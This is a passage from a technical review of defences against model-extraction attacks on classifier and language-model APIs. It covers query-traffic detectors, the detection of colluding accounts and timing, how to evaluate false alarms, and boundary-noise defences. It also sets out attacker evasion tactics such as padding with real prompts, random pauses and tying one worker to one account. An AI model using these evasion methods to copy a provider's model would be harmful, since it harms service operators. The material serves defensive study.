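2. The detector takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and compares it with 20 random batches of past ordinary queries. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure as VarDetect, and averages the 20 results.
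3. It raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which comes from comparing batches of ordinary queries with each other.

The operator needs no examples of attacks. Liu, Guo and Dong, who developed the detector, tested it on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. They also adapted PRADA to text for comparison. The table shows the share of windows that each detector flagged:

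| Attack queries in the window | Traffic-window detector | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

If 5% of the queries in a 1,500-query window are attack queries, those 75 queries can come from one account or from 75. The detector doesn't use account information, so spreading the attack over more accounts doesn't affect detection as long as the queries arrive in the same window. It also means that an alarm doesn't show which accounts sent the attack queries.

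The false-alarm rate is lower than the roughly 5% expected from a threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary comparisons. This is probably because each window's score averages 20 comparisons, so it varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

The tests were also fairly easy, because in many of them the ordinary queries came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews, and the attack queries came from somewhere else, such as Wikipedia text. Customers of a real service send more varied queries, which change from week to week. When Khilar ran a detector of this type on real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary windows, it flagged 11.6% of them. It caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems and 32% of those that used generated coding tasks.

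### Finding accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar's own test looks for a group of accounts and can therefore name suspects. Each week it works as follows:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries and measures how they deviate from the previous four weeks' traffic.
2. It compares the accounts' deviations and picks a group of accounts that deviate together.
3. It scores the group. The score is high if the queries concentrate on one broad topic without the many near-duplicates that ordinary groups tend to send.
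4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost any from past weeks.

Success depends heavily on how the test picks the group. In an invented example, each account's deviation has two numbers, one for mathematics and one for chemistry. Three colluding accounts each have a deviation of (2, 0), and an honest chemistry student has (0, 5). The basic version of the test measures a pattern's strength by adding the squared deviations of the accounts that share it. That gives 3 × 2² = 12 for the colluders and 5² = 25 for the student, so the test picks the student.

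An improved version, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, scales every deviation to the same length and ignores each account's match with itself. The student now matches nobody and gets 0. Each colluder matches the two others, so their shared pattern gets a strength of 2. If the attacker pads the three accounts with enough ordinary queries to shrink their deviations to (1, 0), the basic strength falls from 12 to 3, but the hollowed strength stays at 2. Real padding also adds noise, so the accounts match less closely than in this example.

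Khilar tested both versions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each hashed IP address as an account. In every test week, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, and none sent more than a typical account did. In the weeks Khilar used to develop the method, monitors that examine one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns.

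Khilar then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The third version in the table scores several candidate groups and keeps the highest score. The figures are shares of weekly windows with an alarm, and for campaigns and model tests, an alarm counts only if it disappears when those queries are taken out:

| Added to ordinary traffic | Basic selection | Hollowed selection | Several groups |
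|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign with maths problems from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half padded with real users' prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real users' prompts, with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Customer testing the model from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Customer testing the model from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

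The group test detects naive campaigns in 86 to 100% of unseen weeks. It also responds almost as strongly to customers who send a standard set of maths questions to evaluate the model. The test detects only coordination between accounts and concentration on one topic, and these customers show both. A classifier's operator should expect the same result when a company compares suppliers or audits the model from several accounts.

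Ordinary users also coordinate without meaning to. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. The test can therefore catch a campaign only if the colluding accounts look more unusual than every group of honest accounts that week. No test can detect a campaign whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as honest users' queries. A relay that forwards real customers' requests may come close to that, but Khilar did not simulate relays.

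Attackers can also try to distort the selection step. In one test, Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five accounts that the attacker was willing to lose. Basic selection flagged those five and none of the other 45. Hollowed selection still flagged 49 to 59% of the others in the later weeks, because five extreme accounts don't change the direction the rest share.

The most serious limitation is scale. The colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each window, whereas 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 customers would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. In a related experiment with larger populations, the colluders still scored above the threshold when Khilar gave the test the correct group. The test failed because it could no longer find that group among so many others.

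This suggests using content to extend a list of suspects rather than searching without one. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the same comparison recovered 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That figure is optimistic because Khilar set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data and gave the method the campaign's size. An alarm from the group test can supply the starting list. Of the accounts that the basic version flagged, 94 to 100% were colluders, but the flagged accounts made up only 12 to 31% of the campaign.

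Both of Khilar's papers are single-author preprints, so their results deserve less weight than findings that several groups have reproduced. Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published the failures along with the code, which makes the work easier to check. In the monitoring study, 74 of 184 predictions failed.

### How workers take turns

The times when accounts are busy can expose them even if their queries look ordinary. Khilar's study of dispatchers uses only which account sent each query, when the query arrived and when the answer ended. A dispatcher is the attacker's software that decides which account sends each query. It usually serves several workers, which are closed-loop clients that each handle one query at a time.

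Suppose eight workers send queries through a shared list of 40 accounts in rotation. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment. When one falls idle, its worker soon sends a query from another, so the number of busy accounts stays steady. With 40 independent customers, that number would vary much more.

The occupancy ratio measures this steadiness:

R = Var(N) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M))

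Here Xᵢ is the number of queries that account i has in progress at a given moment, N is the total for all M accounts, and Var is the variance over time. If, over four moments, one account has one query in progress at moments 1 and 3 and another has one at moments 2 and 4, the total is always 1 and R is 0. If both accounts have one query in progress at moments 1 and 3 and none at the other two, the total alternates between 2 and 0. Its variance is 1 and each account's variance is 0.25, so R is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Independent accounts give an R of about 1.

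The calculation for the eight workers and 40 accounts is simplest if the dispatcher picks accounts at random. If each worker has a query in progress 80% of the time, the total number in progress averages 6.4, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the 40 accounts add up to about 6.27, so R is about 0.20. The variance of the total is therefore about a fifth of what it would be if the accounts belonged to separate customers.

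A dispatcher that cycles through a list of accounts in order leaves another trace, because accounts next to each other on the list tend to be busy at overlapping times. The operator can use these overlaps to reconstruct the order of the attacker's list.

Such a list also produces suspiciously similar request totals, which an operator can check without measuring durations. In a public log from Chutes, a platform that runs language models, Khilar found 46 real accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour. Random assignment of the same requests would have put about a third of the accounts outside the range from 173 to 201. Khilar doesn't claim that the group was abusive, and Chutes may allow accounts to be shared in this way.

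### Finding the rest of a campaign from a few accounts

The main use of the timing method is to extend a list of suspects that some other alarm has produced. Khilar calls these known accounts the seed and gives every other account three scores:

- how often it is busy while the seed is idle;
- how often one of its queries starts within a second of the end of a seed account's answer, or the reverse;
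- how often it is busy at the same time as the seed.

To choose between the scores, the method hides each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks the hidden accounts highest. It then uses that score to rank all the other accounts.

Khilar measures the quality of the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. The table gives the AUC after 20 minutes of traffic on a test service with about 700 accounts, when the seed contained 20% of the campaign:

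| How the dispatcher chooses an account | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random, for a legitimate company | 1.00 |
| Sends each query on two accounts and keeps the first answer | 0.98 |
| Calculates the account from the task's identifier | 0.94 |
| At random, for an attacker | 0.92–0.95 |
| Each worker goes through the list separately | 0.85 |
| Keeps one account until the service refuses a query | 0.79–0.81 |
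| All workers share one ordered list | 0.72 |
| Keeps one account for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| Picks the least busy account | 0.62 |

Khilar repeated the test with simulated campaigns inside three hours of the Chutes log, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. The AUC for the company, random choice, task identifiers and doubled queries ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The method does worse on a shared ordered list because each account overlaps mainly with its neighbours on the list, and a random seed may not include those neighbours.

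Even a high AUC can leave many unrelated accounts near the top of the ranking. With 3,000 unrelated accounts and an AUC of 0.95, a campaign account has, on average, 150 unrelated accounts ranked above it. Khilar also took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign had. When the dispatcher chose accounts at random, 72% of those taken belonged to the campaign, but when it picked the least busy account, only 29% did. Blocking every account near the top would hurt honest customers, so the ranking is more useful for deciding which accounts a person should examine next.

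The legitimate company ranks first in the table because it spread its own work over several accounts using the same kind of software. Timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not what they are used for. The initial alarm therefore has to come from signs of extraction, such as a cluster of boundary searches.

An operator can test a suspected link more directly by secretly delaying the end of some answers by 150 milliseconds, with a 50% chance of delay for each answer. If the next query on another account tends to start later after delayed answers than after undelayed ones, the same worker is probably using both accounts. In Khilar's tests, this method linked separate halves of several campaigns, and the probability of so strong an effect arising by chance was about 1 in 2,000. An attacker can defeat the method by adding random pauses of up to two seconds.

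### Searching without a seed, and the cost of escaping

Khilar also tried to find campaigns without a seed, by comparing every account's activity with every other's and looking for the wave that an ordered list produces. This mostly failed. The method missed the simulated campaign in all three hours of Chutes traffic, although it found the real group of 46 accounts in one of those hours. It found a second real group, of 56 accounts, only after Khilar saw the first results and restricted the search to busy accounts.

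Unrelated accounts can look similar by chance, which makes it harder to tell which accounts belong to the same campaign. The time needed to distinguish real links from chance similarities grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an operator can shorten the search by looking at a smaller set, such as accounts opened in the same month. The operator still needs other evidence that a group found this way is working together.

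If an attacker ties each worker to one account, the evasion described earlier, the log shows a handful of steady, separate clients, exactly as if they were honest batch jobs. No timing test can tell the difference. A tight limit makes this evasion slow, but running more workers recovers much of the loss. Khilar compared these attackers' throughput with that of attackers who rotated through a shared list:

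| Queries allowed per account | Workers | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 a minute | 8 | 98–106% |
| 3 a minute | 8 | 55–61% |
| 3 a minute | 40 | 83–87% |

With eight workers and 40 accounts, 32 accounts sit unused, and at 3 queries a minute the eight active accounts soon reach their limits. Running another worker costs little, so a tight limit protects an operator mainly when something else, such as a cap on simultaneous connections, restricts the number of workers.

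Random pauses were a poor way for an attacker who kept rotating to avoid detection. Even with pauses of up to 30 seconds, Khilar's classifier detected the shared list when applied to the campaign's accounts as a group, and the pauses cut throughput by about half in the tests with eight workers. Pauses worked much better against the ranking from a seed, where delays of up to two seconds lowered the AUC from 0.91–0.97 to 0.69 in these simulations.

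### Applying the timing method to a classifier

The occupancy ratio works well for language models because their answers take a long time. The median in the Chutes log was over seven seconds, so an active worker nearly always has a query in progress. A classifier may answer in 50 milliseconds. Khilar's formula for a dispatcher that chooses at random shows how much this matters:

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

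where p is the share of the time that each worker has a query in progress. If a worker pauses for 20 milliseconds between queries, p is 0.71 and R is about 0.29 for 40 accounts, which is still a clear sign of turn-taking. If it pauses for a second, p is 0.05 and R is about 0.95, which is hard to tell from independent customers.

A low daily limit has the same effect when the attacker spreads the queries evenly. Forty accounts sending 200 queries a day each will together send 8,000, which keep the classifier busy for less than seven minutes. The accounts are idle nearly all the time, so there is almost no turn-taking to measure. The operator would do better to compare the accounts' daily totals and check whether a query on one account regularly follows an answer on another. In a boundary search, the operator can also check whether that next query depends on the answer the other account just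 received.

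## Measuring false alarms and missed attacks

Published detection rates were measured on other people's models, mostly with simulated customers. Before acting on a detector's alarms, an operator has to measure how often it flags the service's honest customers and how much an attacker can learn before the first alarm.

### A test on recorded traffic

1. Record several months of ordinary use. Keep each account's queries in order, with their times and the model's answers.
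2. Choose a date, and set the detector's threshold using only traffic from before it.
3. Run the detector unchanged on the traffic after that date and count the false alarms.
4. Add known attacks to the later traffic, no faster than the rate limit allows, and count how many the detector misses.
5. Each time an attack raises an alarm, train a copy on the answers received so far and measure how good it is.
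6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a simulated attacker who knows how the detector works.

Each new query in a boundary search depends on earlier answers, so the attacks in step 4 have to run against a working copy of the service. As in Khilar's tests, an alarm should count as a detection only if it disappears when the attack queries are removed. Each test also needs more than one run. Khilar repeated one test of a group detector four times, changing only the campaign's queries and the sample of ordinary traffic, and got detection rates of 79%, 85%, 88% and 93%.

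The recorded traffic may already contain an attack, so someone should check a random sample of accounts by hand. Odd-looking honest accounts cause most false alarms, so deleting every account that looks odd will make the measured false-alarm rate too low. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against removing uncertain cases from test data for a similar reason.

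They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. In 73% of them, the researchers relied at least partly on information they would not have had in practice, such as data from the test period. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the same fault in intrusion detection, where some methods need the full set of test scores to set a threshold.

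Khilar's experiments show how much better a detector can look when it is tested on the same data used to design it or set its thresholds. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, the version that scores several candidate groups caught 93 to 100% of unpadded campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts. With thresholds set from past data, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%, against a target of 1%. The same version caught 36 to 42% of half-padded campaigns in the weeks used to design it, but none in the 17 later weeks.

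### What a false-alarm rate counts

Juuti and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for PRADA on traffic signs at its strictest setting. The unit is a block of 50 queries. Each simulated client sent 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks, so if the blocks were independent, the share of honest clients with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

The blocks aren't independent, because PRADA tests all the distances it has collected so far, and one unusual client can set off alarms in several blocks in a row. But the test's results give a similar figure. The test had 15 such clients and 1,800 blocks, so 0.1% of the blocks is about two. These came from one or two clients, which is 7% or 13% of the clients.

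Fifteen clients are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. PRADA raised no false alarms for the digit model's 15 clients, but a detector with an 18% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Juuti and colleagues also chose which thresholds to report after seeing the false alarms for these same clients, and that choice partly explains why there were none.

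Rates with different units can't be compared directly. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, and each of these detectors keeps its published rate there:

| Detector | Published rate | Unit | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, traffic signs | 0.1% | Block of 50 queries from one client | 7,300 |
| Traffic-window detector from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* | 0.3% | Window of 1,500 queries from all customers | 730 |
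| Khilar's hollowed selection | 1.9% | Week of traffic | 1 |

The detector with the highest percentage raises the fewest alarms, though a single alarm can flag a whole group of accounts. False alarms accumulate even when the rate is weekly. In Khilar's later weeks, about a quarter of simulated 16-week periods without an attack contained at least one alarm.

For decisions about customers, the most useful measure of false alarms is the share of honest accounts the detector flags over a stated period, such as a month.

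### How many flagged accounts are attackers

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers. The detector catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of honest accounts. That is about 100 honest accounts, so the operator has about 110 accounts to investigate, and only 9% of them belong to attackers.

In general, the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers is

d·a / (d·a + f·h)

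where a and h are the numbers of attacking and honest accounts, d is the share of attackers caught and f is the false-alarm rate per honest account. With 10 attackers and perfect detection, it depends on f as follows:

| False alarms per honest account | Accounts flagged | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 110 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 11 | 91% |

The result depends heavily on the unit of the 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the rate were per block rather than per account, and every account sent 120 independent blocks, the detector would flag about 11,300 honest accounts, and fewer than one in 1,000 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker.

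Arp and colleagues use the term "base rate fallacy" for judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. The mistake is easy to make when a test has as many attackers as honest accounts. With 100 of each, the detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would look almost perfect, because nearly every account it flagged would be an attacker's. Operators rarely know how many attackers they have, so they should calculate what share of flagged accounts would belong to attackers for several possible numbers. With one attacker among the 100,000 accounts, the share would be 1%, and with 100 attackers it would be 50%.

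A second check on the flagged accounts can help. If it clears 95 of the 100 honest accounts and none of the attackers, 10 of the remaining 15 accounts are attackers'. But the honest accounts it sees are unusual, because the first detector flagged them, and whatever triggered that detector may also trigger the second check. The operator should therefore measure the second check's false-alarm rate on accounts that the first detector has flagged.

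### Thresholds that go out of date

Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks of chat traffic, so that 1% of attack-free weeks would raise an alarm, but 12% of later attack-free weeks did. Some users in those later weeks were more extreme than any in the early weeks, and the traffic as a whole had also shifted.

A classifier's traffic can change, for instance when a large new customer arrives. Retraining the classifier also moves its decision boundary, which changes how many ordinary queries fall near it, so the operator has to set the threshold again after each retraining.

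Recalculating the thresholds from whole past weeks worked better, keeping false alarms from Khilar's three group tests just under 2% in the 17 later weeks. The paper advises providers to expect about twice the false alarm rate they aim for. Building artificial calibration weeks by mixing accounts from different weeks did not work, because it breaks up groups of honest customers who do similar things at the same time.

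It also takes a lot of clean traffic to show that a false-alarm rate is low. In one experiment, Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic. If the windows were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share many of the same users and events. Counting each week once, the highest rate r that is still compatible with the result is given by

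(1 − r)²⁴ = 0.05

which makes r about 12%.

As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a false alarm rule out rates above roughly 3/n. Showing that a weekly rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years. Detectors that judge each account separately are easier to test, since 3,000 unrelated accounts without a false alarm would support a rate below 0.1%. But fifty accounts that run the same company's software are related and should count as little more than one.

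### Honest customers who look like attackers

The choice of simulated customers strongly affects how many false alarms PRADA appears to raise. At its strictest setting, many came from a simulated car approaching road signs. Juuti and colleagues built this customer from 207 sequences of 30 photographs, with each sequence showing a single road sign, and shuffled the order of the sequences in each of five runs. Photographs within a sequence are close together and those from different sequences are far apart, so the distances do not follow the bell curve that PRADA assumes for honest clients. The published false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves these sequences out, so it would badly mislead a company that serves cars.

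Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured the same problem for Blacklight, the detector that compares short fingerprints of pictures. Their attackers were altering a picture until the model misclassified it, not copying the model, but both kinds of attack produce near-duplicates. The table shows how many of 100 sequences were flagged, with 50 queries in each. The first number in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet:

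| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with varying random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The noisy pictures resemble what a customer might send to check how robust the model is. Tuning Blacklight removed all the false alarms but made it miss about half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that detectors that compare new queries with earlier ones cannot avoid this trade-off. The trade-off holds even in a simplified model that favours the defender, where natural pictures are well spread out.

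Lee and colleagues got better results with a detector that finds similar queries and then also checks whether the model's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker creates such a correlation by choosing each query in response to earlier answers, whereas the researchers expect the scores for ordinary camera stills to vary independently.

That assumption may fail for the approaching car. The sign gets larger with each frame, so the model's confidence will probably rise steadily, and the scores will be correlated even though nobody is probing. Lee and colleagues also used camera stills to set their thresholds, so the perfect result needs repeating on other kinds of footage.

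Most published tests simulate honest customers by drawing test images at random. These simulated customers never send a video, retry a failed upload or submit only their doubtful cases. They also resemble each other because they all draw from the same collection, so testing five of them is more like testing one customer five times than testing five different customers.

Taking honest and attacking queries from different collections causes another problem, which Arp and colleagues demonstrate with Android malware. A detector found 96% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 85% when both came from Google Play. Google Play's web address was among the five features that most strongly suggested a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Similarly, a test that takes honest queries from one picture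 collection and attacks from another may measure how well a detector tells the collections apart.

An operator of a new service with no real traffic can test the detector on several imperfect substitutes for it. These should include video frames, noisy copies of one picture, audits with paired inputs, and customers who send only borderline cases. The operator can report the false-alarm rate for each substitute separately, because an average would hide which group gets the most false alarms.

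### How good the copy is when the alarm sounds

PRADA detected the targeted attack on the digit model within 140 queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that by then the attacker's natural pictures were already enough to build a copy with 82.9% agreement.

Pal and colleagues measured how accurate the stolen copies were when they blocked attackers at the first alarm. For five attacks on the clothing model that alter natural pictures, the blocked copies were 74 to 77% accurate, compared with 83 to 87% for copies made with the full 100,000 queries. A test that recorded only whether VarDetect raised an alarm would count all five as successful detections, even though each attacker left with a fairly good copy.

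The tester has to train these copies as well as a capable attacker would. With the original gradient attack's fixed training settings, the same number of natural digits gave only 40.0% agreement, so a tester who used them could wrongly conclude that the alarm came in time. If the operator is worried about evasion, the test should also measure how often inputs that fool the copy also fool the target.

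Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers collected in a simulated campaign and tested it on school maths problems, on which it had scored 3.5% before the training. By the first weekly alarm, typically in week 1, its score had risen by 8.8 percentage points. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took three weeks to raise an alarm, and by then the total gain was 12.7 points.

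### An attacker who knows the detector

Public papers describe many detectors, sometimes with code, and an attacker can also learn from which accounts get blocked. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend testing against an attacker who knows the system and looks for its weaknesses. They found that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed used a model of the attacker that was at least partly unsuitable.

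An attacker who knew how Khilar's basic group test calculated its score reduced the test's detection rate from 80% to 31%. The result can also depend on the data. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks that adapt to the detector against Blacklight, with up to 50,000 queries per picture. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they succeeded for 35% and 55% of the pictures.

The test should also record how many extra queries and how much extra time an attacker needs to avoid detection, and how much quality the copy loses. Among Khilar's campaigns, those that escaped every detector gave the small language model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one set of maths problems. Another model, which already had the skill and only needed to learn the format of the answers, improved just as much from campaigns designed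 to look natural, so hiding did not reduce the attacker's gain.

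## Limiting what answers near the boundary reveal

A provider can make extraction harder by changing what it returns, how quickly it answers or whom it serves. Some of these measures can apply to every customer and need no detector. Others take effect only after a detector raises an alarm, so the harm they do to legitimate customers depends on how often the alarm is false.

| Response | Effect on a bisection | Cost to ordinary users | When a false alarm is tolerable |
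|---|---|---|---|
| Return only the label | None, because bisection uses only labels | No scores for ranking cases or choosing a cut-off | Usually, for customers who don't use the scores |
| Randomise answers near the boundary | It may end in the wrong place | Wrong answers in borderline cases | Only where a wrong answer does little harm |
| Slow the account | Same result, later | Waiting | Usually, if a person can lift the limit quickly |
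| Demand computation | Same result, at a higher price | Computing time, especially on slow machines | While the puzzles stay short |
| Ask for verification | None until the provider acts on the reply | Effort and loss of privacy | If the service continues in the meantime |
| Suspend the account | It stops in that account | Loss of the service | Rarely, and only after a person has reviewed the evidence |

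### Returning less detail

A confidence score with six decimal places can take about a million values, so it carries up to 20 bits of information, while a label from a two-class model carries at most one bit. This fits the earlier estimates that an attacker can copy a linear model with 100 features using 101 scores or about 2,000 labels. Rounding the score to two decimals leaves 101 possible values, or up to 6.7 bits, so a rounded score can still reveal as much as several labels.

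In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) rounded the outputs of logistic regressions and small neural networks to two decimals. The stolen copies still agreed with their targets on more than 80% of test inputs.

Removing the scores makes many attacks harder, but the label still changes at the boundary, which is all bisection needs. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) list common attacks that work with labels alone, including gradient steps, active learning and an attack called MixMatch. MixMatch, which also trains on unlabelled pictures similar to those the target was trained on, was the most effective attack they tested.

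An operator who offers explanations must limit them too, since a single counterfactual can replace a whole search. According to *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), adding noise to explanations is a poor compromise because enough noise to prevent extraction reduced the explanations' usefulness more than the attack's success.

### Randomising answers near the boundary

In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed a layer between a two-class model and its customers that sometimes returns the wrong label on purpose. It borrows from differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that an output reveals little about a secret, in this case whether two queries near the boundary have the same true label.

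The operator chooses a distance Δ. Every input closer than Δ to the decision boundary belongs to the boundary zone. To check a query, the layer raises and lowers each feature by Δ, one at a time, and runs the model on each altered input. If any of these changes flips the label, the query is in the zone.

In the loan example with Δ = 1, in thousands, an applicant with an income of 41.5 and a debt of 10 is in the zone, because a debt of 11 would raise the cut-off to 42 and turn the approval into a refusal. At a debt of 10, the zone covers incomes from 38 to 42.

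Outside the zone, customers get the true label. Inside it, they get the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite label otherwise. A smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0.01, the setting in most of the experiments, p is 0.535, so the answers are barely better than coin tosses.

The guarantee concerns two queries in the zone with true labels y₁ and y₂. Whatever answers the attacker receives, the odds that the true labels match must satisfy

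e^(−ε) ≤ P(y₁ = y₂ | answers) / P(y₁ ≠ y₂ | answers) ≤ e^ε

The formula for p follows from this. If both answers are "approve", the true labels match when the layer kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ when it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the first probability to the second equal to e^ε and solving gives p. At ε = 0.01, if the two answers match, the true labels are only 1.01 times as likely to match as to differ.

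### A bisection with one wrong answer

Suppose an attacker repeats the earlier search for the cut-off at a debt of 10, starting from a refusal at 10 and an approval at 100:

| Query | Income sent | True label | Answer returned | Cut-off seems to lie between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | approve | approve | 10 and 55 |
| 2 | 32.5 | refuse | refuse | 32.5 and 55 |
| 3 | 43.75 | approve | approve | 32.5 and 43.75 |
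| 4 | 38.125 | refuse | approve | 32.5 and 38.125 |
| 5 | 35.3125 | refuse | refuse | 35.3125 and 38.125 |
| 6 | 36.71875 | refuse | refuse | 36.71875 and 38.125 |
| 7 | 37.421875 | refuse | refuse | 37.421875 and 38.125 |

The fourth query is the first to fall in the zone, and its answer is wrong. The attacker discards the half of the interval that contains the true cut-off of 40, and further halving can't recover it. The search ends near 38, close to the edge of the zone, because the answers outside the zone are correct. The width of the zone therefore limits how far the noise can move the attacker's estimate from the true cut-off.

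### Why repeated queries must get the same answer

If the layer drew fresh noise every time, the attacker could send 38.125 repeatedly and take the majority answer. The layer prevents this by storing its answer to each query in the zone and returning the same answer if it receives that query again. The stored answers have to apply to all accounts, or the attacker could get a fresh answer from a second account.

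The guarantee covers two answers at a time, though, and its derivation assumes that matching and differing labels are equally likely beforehand. An attacker knows that incomes of 38.12 and 38.13 almost certainly have the same true label. These are different queries, so each gets its own noise, and the attacker can average the answers. This table estimates how many such answers it takes to identify the true label with 95% confidence:

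| ε | Chance of a wrong answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | About 540 |
| 0.64 | 22% | 7 |
| 1 | 16% | 5 |

At ε = 0.01, an attacker would need about 9,000 queries in the zone, up from the 17 that a 20-step bisection places there. Because that number is finite, it contradicts the claim by Zheng and colleagues that an attacker can't find the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a known attack of this kind, which averages the predictions for several altered versions of an input to recover the clean answer.

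An operator could round inputs before looking them up in the store, so that near-duplicate inputs get the same answer. This would make averaging harder, but the method would need testing.

### What the noise achieves and what it costs

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on census records and on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. The targets were logistic regressions and neural networks with 20 hidden neurons, and the attacker used line search with up to 20,000 queries. With Δ = 1/8, on features scaled from −1 to 1, the layer reduced the copies' agreement with the target on inputs in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. In most cases, agreement stopped rising before 5,000 queries.

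The layer reduced agreement in the zone near the boundary by 5 to 7 points more than random flips across all queries did, with the flips set so that overall agreement was the same. The size of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered agreement by up to 12 points, while reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4.

The layer also gave customers wrong answers. At Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, more than 80% of answers matched the model's true label for every model except the logistic regression on census data. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a follow-up by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, reports similar results on ordinary test records, with four of eight models near 90%. Since the layer flips 46% of answers in the zone, a loss of 10% means that about 22% of ordinary records were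 in it. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that most ordinary queries fall far from the boundary.

These averages don't show which users are harmed. The lender that sends only its doubtful applications to an outside model would get almost random answers. Storing the answers also means that an applicant whom the layer wrongly refused would be refused again on resubmission. A fairness auditor would find nearly identical applicants with different outcomes and no reason for the difference.

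Checking whether a query falls in the zone also takes computation. A mushroom record has 113 features, so the layer may need 226 extra predictions per query, two for each feature. It can stop at the first flipped label, but no labels flip for an ordinary query far from the boundary, so that query needs the full check. The follow-up therefore checks only a sample of features when there are many.

It also extends the method to several classes, where the layer swaps the true class with the class across the nearest boundary. Another version replaces the fixed zone with noise that decreases with distance from the boundary. At the settings in the experiments (Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16), the chance of a wrong answer never falls below about 4%, even for the clearest cases. This version protected the models better, but a customer with no borderline queries would still get wrong answers.

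### Extraction near 90%

Yan and colleagues object that, in the 2019 experiments, an attacker with many queries could still reach almost 90% agreement. The follow-up had similar results. In one test, 15,000 queries raised a copy's agreement from 90% to 97% without the defence. The noise cancelled that gain but spoiled 11% of ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues consider this a good trade because an attacker needs many queries to gain the last few points. An operator worried about a rival product may disagree, since a copy with 90% agreement is already useful.

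Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, explain why sacrificing customers' accuracy to hinder an attacker tends to be a poor trade. Suppose 20% of queries fall in the zone near the boundary, and each gets one of two labels at random with equal probability. Customers then get wrong answers to 10% of their queries. The attacker can't distinguish the true model from one that gives the opposite label everywhere in the zone, because both fit the answers equally well. Choosing between them at random gives either 100% or 80% agreement with the true model. The average is 90%, so the attacker's expected error rate is 10%, the same as the customers'.

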